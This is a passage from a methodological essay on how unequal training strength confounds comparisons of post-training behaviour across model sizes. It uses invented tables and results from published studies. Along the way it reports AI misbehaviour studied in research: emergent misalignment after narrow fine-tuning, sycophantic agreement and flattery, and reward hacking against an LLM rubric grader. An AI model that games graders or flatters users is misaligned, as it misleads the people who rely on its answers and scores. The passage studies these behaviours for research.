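If the researchers had stopped at step 28, they would have found misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B but not yet in Llama-3.1-70B. On average, models had completed 93% of their learning on the coding task by the last safe step. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore describe emergent misalignment as a result of overtraining, which is close to saying that it depends on the amount of training. Some smaller models might also have become misaligned in a longer run.

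Size cannot explain the whole pattern either. DeepSeek-V3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base have the same number of parameters, but DeepSeek-V3.1 had already been post-trained. Its average gap was 3.74 points, about twice the base model's 1.82, and its misalignment appeared much earlier.

Other results suggest that larger models did not simply reach the same point sooner. Llama-3.1-8B had finished learning the coding task by step 31 of one run and still showed no significant gap at the end. This is weak evidence because each model's progress was measured as a percentage of its own final performance, so an 8B model at 100% may have learned less than a larger model at 100%.

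Stronger evidence comes from fine-tuning on reckless medical advice, which made all 12 open models misaligned. No model had a safe checkpoint after step 4, so misalignment began early at every size. Its final severity still rose with model size (correlation 0.90). But larger models may have changed more in the remaining steps. The correlation on code also depends heavily on models above 200B, and Schreiber and Goldstein caution that it could come from two models or from differences between families.

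### The training needed to correct a behavior

Canale measured how many examples each model needed to reach a fixed target, which comes closer to separating a model's starting point from how fast it learns. For truthfulness, the target was to choose the false answer in at most 10% of two-choice questions from TruthfulQA. In the fitted trends, a model ten times larger needed about 11 times fewer examples. For questions about goals such as power and survival, the target was a 5% rate of risky answers, and a model ten times larger needed about 3.3 times fewer examples. The results for sycophancy were too uncertain to establish a trend.

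If every model had trained on the same number of examples, the larger ones would often have ended closer to these two targets. A researcher could have taken this as evidence that larger models are inherently safer, even though smaller models might have reached the same level with more training. Some smaller models would still have had difficulty, such as the 0.5B model, which met the target in only one of its six runs on truthfulness and risky answers because its general knowledge declined during the correction.

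Part of the larger models' advantage in truthfulness came from starting closer to the target. Before any correction, the 0.5B model chose false answers 53% of the time and the 72B model only 12%, which left the largest model 2 percentage points from the target. Canale therefore repeated the analysis with a new target of half each model's starting rate. Under the original target, a model ten times larger needed about 8 times fewer examples. Under the new one, it needed 2.7 times fewer, with both figures measured at the first checkpoint to meet the target. The new estimate is uncertain enough that the advantage could be close to zero. For risky answers, the starting rates were similar at every size and the advantage hardly changed.

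This does not fully separate the direct effects of model size from its effects through dose. Canale notes that we can't tell from the relative target how much of the advantage came from pretraining, faster learning or the difficulty of the last few errors. The Qwen2.5 models also differ in depth, width and pretraining settings, so even the direct effect could not be attributed to parameter count alone.

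### When the distortion is small

The distortion from unequal doses may be negligible if the best settings barely change with size. In SFT with LoRA, for example, one learning rate worked well for models from 0.6B to 32B parameters, so a shared rate is unlikely to leave some sizes badly undertrained. In the invented example, doses of 1, 1.05 and 1.1 would give flattery rates of 30%, 31% and 32%, differences too small for most studies to detect.

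But good settings at every size do not guarantee equal training strength, since models with similar loss can still differ in other behaviors. How much unequal training distorts a trend across model sizes also depends on how sensitive the behavior is to training strength. A small difference could matter a lot for emergent misalignment near its onset, and hardly at all for the pronoun choices that Ganguli and colleagues measured.

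*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports no visible size trend. Researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of 7B, 14B and 32B on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking their answers against a list of criteria. Early in training, about 39% of the newly credited criteria did not deserve credit. This share rose by roughly 25 percentage points at all three sizes. A simpler explanation than canceling effects is that neither the effect of size nor the effect of training strength varied much over this fairly narrow range. The two effects could have canceled out, but they would have had to do so at all three sizes.

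Some size trends also exist before post-training begins, so unequal amounts of post-training cannot have caused them. In Canale's tests of the pretrained Qwen2.5 models, agreement with a user's stated view rose from 61% at 0.5B to 96% at 72B. Even light training may remove such a trend. In two of three runs, training on only 128 to 256 examples lowered the 72B model's agreement rate to 55% or less.

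## Study designs that separate size from training strength

Researchers can use four designs to separate the effect of model size from that of training strength. Three of them keep either the settings, the tuning or the effect of training equal across sizes. The fourth measures the behavior at several training strengths for each size. It takes the most computing, but it can explain why the other three give different results.

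### Different trends from one data set

Suppose that researchers train a small and a large model with the same reward model, at three learning rates each. Before training, both models flatter the user in 10% of their answers. In this invented data set, the chat win rate is how often a judge prefers the trained model's answers to those of its own starting version:

| Model | Learning rate | KL (nats) | Chat win rate | Math accuracy | Flattering answers |
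|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 53% | 20% | 14% |
| Small | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 56% | 22% | 18% |
| Small | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 | 60% | 21% | 30% |
| Large | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 | 58% | 51% | 20% |
| Large | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 63% | 49% | 30% |
| Large | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 20 | 57% | 44% | 50% |

The first three designs pick different pairs of runs from this table:

| Design | Small | Large | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
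| Equal settings (2 × 10⁻⁶) | 18% | 30% | +12 points |
| Each size tuned for chat | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Each size tuned for math | 18% | 20% | +2 points |
| Matched at 5 nats | 30% | 20% | −10 points |

The researchers could therefore report that larger models flatter more, equally often or less, without making any error in measurement.

### Equal settings

Training models of different sizes with the same settings shows what one recipe does at each size. This design uses the least compute because it needs only one run per size, or a few with different random seeds. In the main DPO experiments by Mahadik and colleagues, a run took about 23 GPU-hours on average at 0.6B parameters and 165 at 14B. One run at each of their five sizes would take about 425 GPU-hours, compared with 6,723 for all 70 settings they trained.

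The design fails when researchers treat the result as a general fact about size. In the invented data, the 12-point rise holds at one learning rate and depends on the large model moving five times as far at that rate.

Mahadik and colleagues used the same SFT settings for every model size before DPO, including a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$. They reasoned that choosing a separate SFT rate for each size would confound the DPO comparison. They also tested five SFT rates from $10^{-6}$ to $5 \times 10^{-4}$. No rate was best at every size, and the highest was consistently poor, but the shared rate was reasonable at every size, which makes the choice easier to defend. Even with a shared rate, SFT may have changed models of different sizes by different amounts.

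### Separate tuning

Tuning the training settings separately for each model size shows the results a competent developer would get. This requires a training run for every combination of size and setting, although short trial runs can rule out some settings early.

The result depends on the metric the developer tunes for, which may favor the behavior under study. A chat judge that gives flattering answers higher scores will tend to select the runs that flatter more. In the invented data, tuning for chat gives a flattery rate of 30% at both sizes, while tuning for math gives 18% at one size and 20% at the other.

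Published models can have this problem too. *Tulu 3* (2024) describes how the Allen Institute for AI post-trained Llama 3.1 at 8B, 70B and 405B. The developers used development benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, six safety tests and AlpacaEval 2, to guide their choices. Anyone who uses these models to study how truthfulness depends on size is therefore measuring a behavior that helped shape the recipe. The remedy is to leave the behavior under study, and anything close to it, out of the tuning metric.

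Tuning each size separately can also make the largest model look worse than it is, if that model gets the least tuning. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) chose learning rates with a separate sweep for each size of GPT-3, but only very roughly at 175B. When training on whole books failed to improve the 175B model, they listed the lack of tuning, due to cost, among the possible reasons. The Tülu 3 developers also had to limit tuning at 405B. Giving every size the same number of trials would avoid this problem, but most of the budget would then go to the largest model.

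Wu and colleagues combined separate tuning with loose matching. They generally chose the KL coefficient ad hoc to reach a range of divergence they "deemed reasonable", and used 0.02 for most runs. This probably kept any model from drifting very far, but two models within that range can still differ severalfold in KL.

### Matched effect

To match sizes on a measure of dose, a researcher can save checkpoints during each run and compare the ones where the measure has the same value. This takes little extra work if every run reaches that value. Otherwise, some sizes need more runs with other settings.

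Studies often match models on KL divergence, but equal divergence can mean unequal changes in behavior. Matching on reward gain requires the same reward model for every size, and some policies may reach the target partly by exploiting that model's errors. A gain on a benchmark is easier to interpret, but scores can't exceed 100%. After DPO, the Tülu 3 models solved 84.3% of the GSM8K problems at 8B and 93.5% at 70B, so the 70B model could gain at most 6.5 more points.

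Matching models on KL and matching them on reward can lead to different comparisons. In experiments with checkable problems, Tülu 3 started reinforcement learning either from a DPO model or from the weaker SFT model it was trained from. Both could reach the same training reward, but at the same $\beta$ the SFT model moved further in KL to get there. Small models may likewise start further from good answers. They would then have more KL than large models at the same reward, and less reward at the same KL.

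Matching models of different sizes on the behavior being studied, such as flattery, forces the trend across sizes to be flat. Researchers could still compare how much training each size needed to reach 20% flattery, as Canale did for truthfulness, or compare other behaviors at that point. Matching on reward has a milder version of this problem if the reward model scores flattering answers higher, because models with equal gains in reward are then partly matched on flattery too.

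Sometimes models of different sizes have no dose in common. In the example, the small model covers 1 to 5 nats and the large one 5 to 20, so they overlap only at 5 nats. Without the highest learning rate, the small model would stop at 2 nats, and matching the two models would require extrapolation.

Real runs can differ in this way. Çağatan and Akgün's 6.9B model used only a small KL budget when the KL penalty was well tuned. In the final reinforcement learning run for the 70B Tülu 3 model, the KL divergence stayed well below 1, and the developers think the lower learning rate was probably the reason. At a higher rate they had tried earlier, the divergence could explode at the start and lower the average score. Matching the 70B model to a smaller one at a moderate KL might therefore take considerable tuning.

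The low divergence also makes the published results harder to interpret. Reinforcement learning lowered the average safety score by 1.7 points for the 8B model and 0.7 for the 70B model. The larger model may have been more robust, or training may have changed it too little to lower its score much.

### Full curves

A full curve shows the behavior at several training doses for each model size. In the invented data, both models start at 10% flattery, and each nat adds 4 percentage points in the small model and 2 in the large one. At any given learning rate, the large model moves four to five times as far. The trends differ because the large model is less sensitive to each nat of training but gets more of it.

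This design needs the most compute. Five sizes, four doses and two reward models would take 40 separate runs. Saving checkpoints reduces the number of runs because each run then supplies several doses, but each checkpoint still needs testing. Mahadik and colleagues tested checkpoints roughly every tenth of a run in their main experiments, and evaluation took 2,603 GPU-hours on top of the 6,723 for training. A checkpoint from the middle of a long run may behave differently from the final checkpoint of a short run because the long run's learning rate has not yet fallen.

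Curves can mislead if the researcher changes the dose through different settings at different model sizes. Lambert writes that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given divergence, whereas Gao and colleagues found no measurable improvement in true reward. If Lambert is right for a given setup, two runs of the same model with different penalties could reach the same KL divergence but differ in quality. It is safer to vary the same setting at every size, such as the number of steps, and keep the others fixed.

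Bai and colleagues covered the widest range of model sizes, plotting reward against KL for seven policy sizes, but they measured reward rather than a behavior such as flattery. A second reward model is valuable because the trend may depend on which reward model is used, just as the trend in the story-writing study by Raychev and colleagues depended on the kind of judge.

A few points on a curve can be enough to change a conclusion. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports the average safety scores of the Allen Institute's 7B and 32B reasoning models after each stage of post-training:

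| Stage | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 65.8 | 64.8 |
| DPO | 67.7 | 65.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, first release | 70.7 | 68.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, extended run | — | 83.6 |

The 32B model scored slightly lower on safety than the 7B model after every shared stage. The developers then extended its reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps, and its score rose to about 13 points above the 7B model's. Comparing the first releases would suggest that size slightly reduces safety, but comparing the 7B model with the extended 32B run would suggest that size greatly improves it. A similarly extended 7B run would show how much of the new gap comes from the extra training.

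### A check that takes four more runs

Researchers who have compared sizes at one learning rate can test the result with four more runs, training the smallest and largest models at half and double that rate to see whether the trend keeps the same sign. Based on the average GPU-hours per run in the DPO experiments, these runs would take about 377 GPU-hours for 0.6B and 14B models, less than the original comparison of all five sizes.

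The most important comparisons are the crossed ones, which pair the small model at double the baseline learning rate with the large model at half, and the reverse. Comparing the models only at the same rate can make an effect of training strength look like an effect of size. In the invented data, the large model flatters more at all three shared rates, by 6, 12 and 20 percentage points. But the small model trained at $4 \times 10^{-6}$ flatters in 30% of its answers, compared with 20% for the large model at $1 \times 10^{-6}$, and this pair happens to have the same KL.

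If the trend has the same sign in both crossed comparisons, it is robust to changing the ratio of the two learning rates by a factor of four in either direction. That range includes the fourfold difference predicted from width and depth together between the 1B and 8B Llama models, but not the tenfold fall in the best DPO learning rate that Mahadik and colleagues found for chat between 1.7B and 14B. If the sign flips, the original result may still be correct for its recipe, but it does not support a general claim about size. The KL of each run then helps identify which comparison is closest to equal training strength.

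The check does not vary the reward model, $\beta$ or the data, and it can miss a rise and fall among the middle sizes. Doubling the rate may also make the large model collapse, and we would then learn little from that run about how a working model behaves. With 500 test prompts per model, the difference between 18% and 20% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so its sign could easily be due to chance. The difference between 20% and 30% is more than three standard errors, though the standard error does not include variation between training runs.

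### How open recipes change with size

Developers who publish their settings often change them with size, so their finished models rarely provide an equal-settings comparison. The oldest of these recipes, in *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), halved the SFT learning rate for its 70B model but listed one DPO setting for all sizes. Others changed more. *OpenELM* (2024) covers four small models from Apple, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the predecessor of Olmo 3, and *Reasoning with OmniThought* (2025) describes SFT on long reasoning examples. These are their learning rates, with those of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3:

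| Models | Stage | Learning rate, from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenELM 270M, 450M, 1.1B, 3B | Instruction tuning | 2 × 10⁻⁵, 3 × 10⁻⁵, 5 × 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ |
| Tülu 3 8B, 70B, 405B | SFT | 5 × 10⁻⁶, 2 × 10⁻⁶, 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Tülu 3 8B, 70B, 405B | DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷, 2 × 10⁻⁷, 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Tülu 3 8B, 70B, 405B | Reinforcement learning | 3 × 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁷ |
| OLMo 2 7B, 13B | Reinforcement learning | 4 × 10⁻⁷, 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
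| OmniThought 7B, 32B | SFT | 8 × 10⁻⁵, 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, 32B | SFT | 5 × 10⁻⁵, merge of runs at 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, 32B | DPO | 8 × 10⁻⁸, 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, 32B | Reinforcement learning | 10⁻⁶, 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

Most of these learning rates fall with model size, but OpenELM's rise fivefold. Its developers chose the rate and number of epochs by average accuracy. The 3B model trained for 10 epochs, compared with 5 for the 270M model. Both its rate and its number of epochs were the highest in the search, so its best settings may lie beyond the tested range. Multiplying rate by epochs gives a tenfold difference between the two models, which crudely suggests that tuning each size separately can lead to very different amounts of training.

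Developers report choosing learning rates for different model sizes by experiment, by custom, or by both. The Tülu 3 developers found the SFT rates at 8B and 70B through a search. They lowered the DPO rate at 70B because this was common practice in SFT of larger models, then tested the change. On their final data mix, $2 \times 10^{-7}$ scored 74.35 and the 8B rate, $5 \times 10^{-7}$, scored 71.14. On another mix, the lower rate scored 71.17 and the higher rate scored 72.74, so the best tested rate at 70B would have been the same as at 8B. The adjustment therefore reflects the data as well as the model's size. At 405B, they followed earlier work in training larger models with a "lighter touch".

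The Olmo 3 developers chose the SFT and DPO settings through benchmark sweeps, followed by informal "vibe tests". Their list of reinforcement learning settings does not explain why they doubled the learning rate for the 32B model, but the other settings suggest a reason. The 32B model used batches twice as large and trained for 750 steps instead of 1,400, so it generated about 768,000 attempts, close to the smaller model's 717,000. The learning rates summed over all steps were also similar. By these measures, the two models got almost the same amount of training, though the measures do not show whether it affected them equally.

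In SFT, both models trained on about 45 billion tokens, but the 32B model used batches four times as large and so took about a quarter as many steps. A reader who saw only the learning rates might think the 32B model trained more strongly.

### What to report for each size

A paper that compares sizes can make its result much easier to interpret by reporting a few measurements for each one:

- The KL divergence from the reference policy at the tested checkpoint, per answer and per token. Lambert notes that researchers already follow KL closely during training, partly because a very large value can reveal a bug, so reporting it should cost little.
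- The gain in reward, from the reward model used in training and from a separate one. Wu and colleagues set the average reward of human-written summaries to zero, which made rewards easier to compare between runs.
- Average answer length before and after training, since longer answers accumulate more KL and some judges prefer them.
- The behavior under study before training, so that readers can see how far each size had to move.
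- Every learning rate tried, the metric used to choose among them, and the batch size and number of steps. The KL coefficient needs the same care: *Tulu 3* gives it as 0.07 in one place and 0.7 in another for the final 70B run.
- The sampling temperature used in testing. In the book-summarization project, the best temperature for the supervised models was about 0.6 at 6B and 0.3 at 175B, so one temperature can also suit some sizes better than others.
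- The number of random seeds and the spread of results. Average scores for Tülu 3 SFT models ranged from 59.8 to 60.1 over five seeds at 8B, but from 70.0 to 72.6 over three seeds at 70B. The developers kept the best run at each size, so a paper should also state whether its results come from the best seed or the average.
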